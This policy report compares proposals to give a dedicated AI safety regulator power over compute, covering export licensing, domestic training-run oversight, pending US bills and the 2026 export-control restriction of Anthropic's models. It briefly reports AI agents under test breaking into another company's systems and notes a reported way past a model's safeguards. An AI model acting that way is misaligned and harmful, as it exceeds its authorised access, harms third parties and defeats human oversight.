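# Proposals to give compute oversight to a dedicated AI safety regulator

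## Compute as a point of control, and who holds it today

Compute is the processing power developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Because the most capable models need so many of these chips, a government that controls the chips, or what developers do with them, has some control over the technology. In the United States, export-control and security agencies hold most of that control and use it mainly to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals. Since 2023, legislators and researchers have proposed giving some or all of it to a safety regulator, meaning a commission, agency or office whose statutory purpose is to reduce the risks of the most capable AI. A compute authority is any public body with legal power over AI chips, data centers or training runs, whatever its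 purpose.

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Official texts usually abbreviate it as FLOP, for floating-point operation. In a training run, a developer makes a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The total number of operations measures the size of the run. The chips that do this work form a cluster, wired together inside one data center or across several so they can share a single computation. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and most US bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, wrongly defines FLOPs as operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip rather than the size of a run.

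### Why compute can be governed

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One such chip would need about 8,000 years to complete 10^26 operations, and 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. Even with newer, faster chips, a developer who wants to train at this scale has to buy or rent thousands of scarce chips, house and power them, and keep them busy for weeks or months. An outsider has some chance of noticing each of these activities.

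Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the case for compute as a point of control on a comparison with nuclear materials. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, restricts trade in a list of sensitive goods, each made by 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. The chips are also physical objects that officials can number, register and count. Only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, which they do once or twice a year, using much of their own computing power for months.

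Developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, and sometimes only after release, but a developer must plan the size of a training run beforehand. The number of operations is a crude proxy for danger, but it is available early enough to act on. Belfield adds that a government could withhold chips, letting a company accumulate a large cluster only if it accepts oversight.

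This all assumes that capability will keep depending on compute. Belfield grants that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, or if developers could spread a training run over many distant sites. Remote access is already a weakness. A company in Shanghai can rent a cluster in Malaysia over the internet, so knowing where the chips are is not enough to establish who is using them or what for.

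### Four powers

"Oversight of compute" usually runs together four legal powers that a legislator could grant separately:

1. The power to know: companies must report their chips, data centers or training runs, or enter them in a registry.
2. The power to permit: nobody may export a chip, or start a run, without a license.
3. The power to inspect: officials or auditors may check whether the reports are true.
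4. The power to stop: an official may halt a shipment or a run, or withdraw a license.

Belfield's plan for domestic regulation has all four, phased in over time. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier run and later need its approval. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive usage reports and could eventually inspect the chips for tampering. A run that broke the rules should be halted. In one inspection method, the auditor remotely sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing.

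The powers depend on one another. A licensing office that cannot inspect has to rely on what applicants tell it, and an official with authority to stop a run can do little about one that nobody has reported. But some powers are much more burdensome than others. A registry needs a secure database and people to maintain it, while a license makes every applicant wait for the agency, so delays at the agency slow the industry.

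Proposals also need to specify what each power covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, distinguishes between the hardware, the creation of a model and its dissemination. A bill that gives a regulator "inspection authority" without specifying which of these it covers leaves open whether the inspector may count chips in a warehouse or examine a model halfway through training.

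### The present holders

For chips that leave the country, a single agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally holds a version of each power. BIS runs US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which the Secretary of Commerce acts in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

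The permitting power is the best known, and BIS uses it on a large scale. It approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived. BIS also gets information from applicants and intelligence agencies. It can check a foreign buyer before it issues a license, and ECRA provides for monitoring how buyers use the goods afterwards. BIS can stop a trade by revoking a license without notice or by sending a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on a named item without a published rule.

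Since November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has claimed power over the use of chips abroad as well as their sale. Under its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center operator also needs a license if it takes on such customers later. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where older texts have "AI", because a recent executive order changed the official term.) The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, in one data center or across linked ones (roughly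 750 H100s).

Under the same rule, BIS's power depends partly on where the buyer has its headquarters. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS can therefore decide whether to allow chip exports to a local firm's data center in Malaysia, but if an American firm builds an identical one there, BIS can only require reports under this provision.

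An agency can have formal authority over a rule without deciding its contents. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. If the White House can have a rule drafted elsewhere and issued under BIS's name, moving BIS's legal powers to a safety regulator would not necessarily give that regulator control over the decisions.

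### How an export license application proceeds

An exporter applies to BIS, which examines the chips, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the procedure after that (Federal Register, *Administration of Export Controls*, 1995). In a message to Congress, Clinton named the order's two principles: the government must settle every application within 90 days or refer it to the president, and other departments may review any application they wish. BIS includes the steps in its own regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Part 750*).

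| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, first check, referral | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Departmental review | Defense, State and Energy each recommend approval or denial | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee, if they disagree | The chair alone, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
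| Export Administration Review Board | Department heads, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The president | 5 days to appeal, no limit to decide | 90 |

The limits add up to exactly 90 days, but that total excludes time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions, for officials to check a foreign buyer, or for another government to supply assurances about end use. An exporter can therefore wait much longer than 90 days without anyone missing a deadline. Even the internal limits may be flexible, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes the 14 days as an average.

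The procedure favors reaching a decision and gives Commerce an advantage over the other departments. A department that sends no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, and one that wants a denial must cite the statute and the regulation behind it. Commerce chairs every committee. If BIS intends to deny a license, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The executive order itself gives nobody a right to go to court.

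Defense focuses mainly on national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear proliferation, and State on those grounds and several others, including terrorism and sanctions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency attend without a vote. The 1995 order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the government merged that agency into the State Department in 1999. That leaves four voting departments, and the order as published has no rule for a tie. BIS's regulations still named the agency in March 2026.

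None of the reviewers is responsible for AI safety. They can consult specialist groups on missiles, nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft, but the regulations list no such group for AI. They mostly ask where the chips will go and who will use them. If a trusted buyer in a friendly country planned to train a dangerous model, it is not obvious who would raise the matter.

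A president could fix that part without Congress. The order already lets Commerce refer applications to other agencies, and a new order could add a member to the committees. ECRA would not prevent this, because the U.S. Code says licensing should be consistent with the 1995 procedures only as a "sense of Congress", which is not binding.

### No license for training at home

No federal statute requires a license for a training run on US soil. A company that buys 100,000 chips in the United States and trains a model on them in Texas exports nothing and has no license application to file. Export law does cover some conduct inside the country, such as showing controlled technology to a foreign national, and in June 2026 the government used an export-control directive to restrict access to two AI models.

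The Institute for Law & AI reviewed eleven groups of existing laws and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. The closest was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report the training of powerful models to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act also includes an allocation power, which a president could in theory use to reserve chips for companies that meet safety conditions. The institute considered that unlikely because no president had used the power since the end of the Cold War. Its memorandum predates the revocation, and the authorization it describes ran only to September 2025, so anyone drafting a proposal on this basis would need to check what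 is still in force.

The federal measures introduced since then are voluntary. A CSIS survey running to June 2026 found no federal framework. It describes an executive order from that month that lets companies choose whether to show the government their models before release. It also describes testing agreements between five developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) credits the order with the basic structure of a workable regime but faults it for leaving that regime optional. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

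The accord gained deadlines in the first week of December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Director of National Intelligence, a security official, chairs the task force that negotiated the pledges.

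State laws provide limited oversight. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. These laws mostly give states the power to obtain information, and they concern models more than compute. California's S.B. 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that supply compute, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the later California and New York laws apply only to developers.

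Congress is considering AI bills but has not enacted any of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bill with a full licensing system, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, when the training run is already over.

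A safety regulator could take over existing powers to control chips crossing the border, but Congress would first have to create most of the powers over domestic training runs. The question is whether to move the powers over compute to a safety regulator, leave them with the agencies that hold them now, or divide them between the two.

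## The proposals compared: which body would hold which powers

Most proposals for a safety regulator since 2023 would give it power over AI models, but few would give it power over chips. None of the main AI safety bills in Congress would take export licensing away from BIS. Several proposals use compute only to decide which developers have duties. For example, a bill can apply to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations without letting the regulator control who buys chips or limit the size of training runs.

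### From the 2023 hearing to a first bill

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. When a senator asked where the line should be, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest to write, though a capability threshold would be more accurate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a cabinet-level body and a safety review before release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, building on existing agencies.

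Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework that September. It would require companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which would grant licenses and audit the applicants. The framework covered chips separately, under national security. There the senators recommended export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, but they did not assign those controls to the oversight body. Most later bills would likewise have a new body oversee models and leave chips to existing agencies.

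Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a different framework in April 2024. It covered only extreme risks (biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber), but it applied to hardware, training and release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report large purchases and verify their customers' identities. Developers would notify the regulator before a frontier training run and would need a license to release the resulting model. The senators left open whether the regulator would be an interagency body, an existing department or a new agency.

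By December they had settled on the Commerce Department, and with Senator Maggie Hassan they introduced S.5616, a bill to establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. One section covers models, integrated circuits (chips) and "infrastructure-as-a-service", which means computing power rented over the internet. Hardware sellers would report to the same office that reviewed the models, so an official could compare a developer's account of a training run with the chips the developer had bought or rented. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended, so nobody had to work out how these reports would fit with the ones BIS already receives.

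Advocacy groups went further in the same year. The Center for AI Policy, then a Washington group, wrote a model bill for a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The agency would issue permits for the riskier systems, record sales of high-performance chips, and hold emergency powers to halt dangerous work. ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed in *A Narrow Path* that each country set up a national AI regulator to issue separate licenses for large computing clusters, training runs and applications. Both plans would make the safety regulator a full compute authority, but neither was introduced as a bill.

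### Testing in the Energy Department

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), which dropped their earlier idea of an independent body and would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and own some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it is used to both classified work and computing on this scale. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights (the parameters that training produces) and details of the training. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

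The bill also forbids anyone to deploy a covered system without complying, but to comply, a developer only has to join the program and answer requests. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, because a developer could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The ban also doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, since the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

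The compute threshold would be hard to enforce because Energy could demand information only from covered developers, and a developer is covered only if its system exceeds 10^26 operations. If a company says its latest model took 9 × 10^25, the bill gives Energy no right to see the records that would prove or disprove this. Sales or rental records, which S.5616 would have provided, would at least give Energy a way to check, since a run that kept 30,000 H100s busy for five months would probably have exceeded the threshold.

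The timing is unclear too. The definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, which suggests that the duties start before the run does. But an advanced system is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through its first run of that size could argue that it doesn't have such a system yet.

S.2938 would require the Department of Energy to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days, but Congress would have to pass another law to put it into effect. The recommendation would include proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage", compute inputs and cloud computing. It would also cover licensing requirements and whether the work needs a new agency. The Secretary could not change the 10^26 threshold without a joint resolution of Congress. The bill went to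 the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

### A shutdown power in Homeland Security

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power. Lieu's office says the largest developers would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records so that investigators can work out what went wrong.

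This proposal would mainly give Homeland Security the power to shut models down, with some power to obtain information after an incident. The department is a sensible choice if the emergency resembles a cyberattack, since it already coordinates the defense of civilian networks. Carrying out a shutdown is harder than ordering one, because copies of a model may be running in a dozen data centers, some of which belong to other companies. The department would depend on the developer to list them all. It could check that list against a record of large clusters and their tenants, but the power to order a shutdown wouldn't by itself give it such a record.

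Two narrower bills have followed. The American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, 2026, would impose mandatory requirements, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). By contrast, the scheme in President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing before release. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. A regulator could exercise this power to monitor capabilities without counting chips.

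### Three bills for a regulator in Commerce

The three leading bills of late 2026 all put the regulator in Commerce, the department that contains BIS.

The FRONTIER Act has existed in two versions that are easy to confuse. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including audits, risk assessments and incident reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the cosponsors, gives this official the power to make rules, receive registrations and incident reports, and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers'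 safety practices. The government would mostly oversee the IVOs rather than assess developers itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text creates this office in a single line of the definitions. It also notes that the bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers.

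Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since rewritten the bill. Her office published a summary on November 19, carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. It relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the government block dangerous models.

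Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs. Schiff introduced it on December 3 as part of a "major AI safety package" (release, Targeted News Service). In September, he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require every company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act's release license is the strictest permitting power of the three.

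The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. They are Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs's office, the bill they outlined on November 19 would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal a floor for state laws, and Beyer said the sponsors were still consulting experts and the relevant committees. The December draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal standards. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release of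 a model that looked unacceptably dangerous.

The MONITOR and SAFE bills would both let a regulator keep a model off the market, but they differ in what happens when the regulator is slow. A developer that needs a license has to wait for an answer, while one subject to a blocking power can go ahead once it has met the standards, unless the Secretary objects. An overworked regulator would delay the industry under licensing and miss dangerous models under a blocking power.

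The proposals also differ in when the check takes place. SAFE's evaluators would test a model before internal use as well as before release. The earlier test matters for AI that does AI research, because a company could use such a model to develop its successor for months without releasing it. Approval at release would come too late to prevent that.

| Proposal | Host body | Who has duties | Powers | Reach | Status |
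|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | New independent body | Developers of advanced general models or high-risk uses | Know, permit, inspect | Models | Framework, September 2023 |
| S.5616 | New office in Commerce | Developers of frontier models; sellers and renters of compute | Know; review of models | Chips (reports) and models | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy model bill | New agency | Developers of riskier systems; holders of advanced chips | All four | Chips, training runs and models | Never introduced |
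| ControlAI plan | National AI regulator | Operators of large clusters; developers | All four | Data centers, training runs and applications | Advocacy proposal, 2024 |
| S.2938 | Energy | Developers above 10^26 operations | Know; testing of models | Training information and models | In committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Largest developers | Know (incidents), stop | Models in use | Introduced July 2026 |
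| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary in Commerce | Frontier developers, graded by size | Know; inspection through IVOs | Models | Introduced July 2026 as H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in Commerce | Frontier developers | Inspection through IVOs; blocking of models | Models | Summary published November 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Developers of advanced models | Permit; inspection through IVOs; blocking of models | Models at release | Introduced December 2026 |
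| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce | Frontier developers | Know, inspect, stop | Models, including internal use; inputs to development | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

### Which proposals reach compute

S.2938 fits the pattern of using compute as a threshold without overseeing the chips themselves, but other bills fit it less well. The July FRONTIER text varies its duties with the size of the developer, so these bills don't sort companies by compute alone. S.5616 would have overseen chips directly, by collecting reports about them.

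Even S.5616 would not have taken any powers from BIS, and export applications would have gone through the same review as before. The new office would have received information about chips in the United States, which export licensing doesn't supply. The same is true of chip registration in the Center for AI Policy's bill. The proposals that cover compute would mostly create new powers rather than move existing ones to a safety regulator. Transferring export licensing would require rewriting ECRA or the arrangements under it, which the sponsors of these bills have not attempted.

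Placing the new regulator in Commerce makes the distinction less sharp, because it and BIS would answer to the same Secretary. If the two offices disagreed about a large shipment of chips, the Secretary could overrule either one. That would help coordination, but it would also expose the safety regulator to any pressure the Secretary faces over exports. S.2938 would put the two powers in separate departments. Energy would have information about the model and Commerce would have information about the chips, but neither secretary could order the other to share it.

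Some proposals from industry also favor Commerce. Anthropic has drafted a bill that, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, asks for more than most of the bills offer. He wants the government to be able to block risky training as well as releases, and suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The power to block training is a form of power over compute, since the regulator would decide whether a cluster may carry out a particular computation, though not who may own the cluster.

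The Center for AI Policy and ControlAI plans would give a safety regulator the most authority over compute, as measured by the four powers. S.5616 would have given it a useful part of the power to know. Among the current bills, only the SAFE draft has a provision, just a few words long, that might do something comparable.

### The power over "inputs"

The SAFE draft, as Hashim and colleagues quote it, would let CAISI make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

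The quoted words do not mention compute, but on an ordinary reading they cover it. Compute is one of the main inputs to a frontier model, along with data and the work of researchers, some of which AI systems now do, and it is the easiest to measure. A court might still require more explicit wording. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic and political significance, and a limit on the largest training runs in the country could well qualify. The sponsors could make the authority explicit by adding "including computing power."

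The bound's effect also depends on whether it applies to each training run or to all development work in a year. A developer with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 useful operations a year. If CAISI limited each run to 3 × 10^26, the developer could still do four such runs a year, so the limit might barely affect it. If the same limit applied to all of its development work for the year, the developer would have to use about three quarters of its chips for something else, such as serving customers. The draft's phrase "inputs to the development" could support either version. The annual version would also cover the compute that AI agents use for research, which a limit on training runs would miss.

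Neither version would stop capabilities from growing. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given model to a third of what they were, a limit of 3 × 10^26 operations would allow a model that used to require 9 × 10^26. The draft's other option, a bound on the growth of capabilities, would address this directly, but CAISI would need a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily game. A regulator would probably want to use both, and to lower the compute limit from time to time.

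It is unclear who would choose the number. In the quoted text, the companies "specify" the bounds, which could mean that each company proposes its own and CAISI holds it to them. CAISI would then be supervising each company's plan more than setting a limit itself. That might work well with a cautious developer, but with a reckless one CAISI would need the power to reject the proposal and impose a figure, and a drafter should grant that power expressly.

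Evaluators inside a company could check its logs to see how many chips a run was using, but they would have more trouble tracking compute rented from another firm under a subsidiary's name. CAISI could ask cloud companies for their records, if the final bill covers them. Without those records, it would have to enforce a compute limit mainly using documents the developer chose to show it.

Despite these gaps, the provision would cover something BIS cannot. A limit on inputs would apply to the developer wherever its chips are, whether in Texas or, if the final bill covers work abroad, in Malaysia. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting a Malaysian cluster, which BIS's November rule is meant to prevent. So even if the SAFE draft became law and "inputs" were read broadly, BIS would still decide where chips may be sold, while the regulator would control how much compute a developer uses.

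### The case for leaving chips with BIS and Defense

Because the main bills leave export licensing alone, the people who run it have had little reason to argue against transferring it. Their case has to be inferred from what they have said about the purpose of the controls. In September 2022, a few weeks before BIS's first broad restrictions on AI chips for China, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in fields such as advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee who ran BIS, announced the withdrawal of a Biden rule on chip exports and promised to work with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries".

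Sullivan and Kessler served presidents with very different export policies, but both treated a chip sale as a decision about which countries should have the technology. Congress took much the same view in ECRA's statement of policy, where it called for "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the national security and foreign policy agencies.

This institutional argument is strong for exports. Defense can judge whether a cluster would help a rival's weapons program, and State knows how a refusal would affect relations with an ally. A safety regulator would have neither kind of expertise at first. If its statute limited it to considering the risk of catastrophic accidents, it might also approve a sale to a careful, well-run laboratory in China that Defense would refuse. It would have to consult the same departments anyway, and exporters would either need a second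 license or have to wait through another stage of review for the first.

The existing agencies have the opposite blind spot, about what a trusted buyer plans to train. Giving a safety regulator a vote on the review committees, or a right to see certain applications and object, would mostly correct it without moving licensing to the regulator.

The argument applies much less to domestic training, where leaving powers as they are would mean having no compulsory permit. The Trump administration has chosen this deliberately, at least in Executive Order 14409. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, particularly when a developer drafts a bill. But it doesn't favor BIS over a safety regulator, because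 chipmakers have at least as much reason to lobby the office that licenses their exports.

A harder disagreement is over the lead that Sullivan wanted to keep. If a safety regulator slows American developers, Chinese ones may catch up, and national security officials would then have good reason to oppose it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. These companies train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, which is called distillation, and they could also steal American models and algorithms. The size of the effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying and how much from Chinese developers' own research and chips. The intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate that than a new safety regulator, which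 is a good reason to give them a say in how tight a domestic limit should be, even if the regulator sets it.

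## Export controls used as a safety license in 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to keep an AI model off the US market, although no federal statute requires a license to release one. A developer had released a model with dangerous abilities, and another company had reported a way around the model's safeguards. A safety regulator would normally handle such a problem, and this case is the clearest example of how existing agencies act when they have to do that work.

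### April to July

In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to its new model, Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic warned that Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software that a wider release would be too risky. The company was already on bad terms with the government. It had asked for limits on military use of its models, contract talks with the Defense Department had broken down, and in March the department had declared it a supply-chain risk.

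On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days for the examination, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA's director would decide which models the scheme covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Commerce Department would only be consulted, through its standards institute.

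Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, which is narrower than a ban on licensing. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could impose a license requirement under a different statute ten days later without breaching the order.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on June 9, alongside Mythos 5 for selected organizations. Amazon's researchers soon found what they considered a way past the safeguards. Amazon told senior officials about it on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* in the newsletter keepingpacenews. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving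 either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick apparently intended this. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a phone call that evening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the letter meant the model couldn't be out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

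The restrictions ended in two steps. Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and its own foreign staff in a June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when a third letter ended the license requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

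OpenAI is not publicly known to have received such a letter, but it also held back a model. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The delay therefore lasted about 12 days, and OpenAI had no formal decision it could challenge.

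### How an export rule stopped a release at home

The June 12 letter was an is-informed letter, which BIS sends confidentially to a single company under its Export Administration Regulations. The license requirement takes effect immediately because ECRA exempts BIS from ordinary rulemaking. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters typically concern particular customers that may have links to weapons programs, whereas this one applied to every foreign person.

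Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and would stay in force until BIS replaced it.

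The letter affected Americans because of the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. (Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.) A chipmaker can usually comply by restricting which employees have access to certain designs, but a company with a public chatbot has to check every user's nationality or shut the service down. The letter therefore had the same effect as a recall, even though it didn't prohibit Anthropic from serving US citizens.

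### What the company could contest

Commerce's case depended on at least four propositions, and Anthropic could have disputed each of them:

1. **The model is controlled "technology".** The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter didn't identify the item. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as technology.
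2. **Answering a user's prompt counts as releasing the model.** BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A Fable user never receives the weights.
3. **A rule about certain countries' military intelligence can justify a worldwide requirement.** The letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as people in China, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.
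4. **Commerce followed the required procedure.** ECRA provides for an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Whether an interim control can come first is open to argument.

The second proposition matters most for an online service. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce would probably point to distillation, arguing that access gives away some of the technology if rivals can train on a model's answers. But BIS doesn't count it as a deemed export when someone hands over object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay concludes that calling access a release would be "a considerable stretch".

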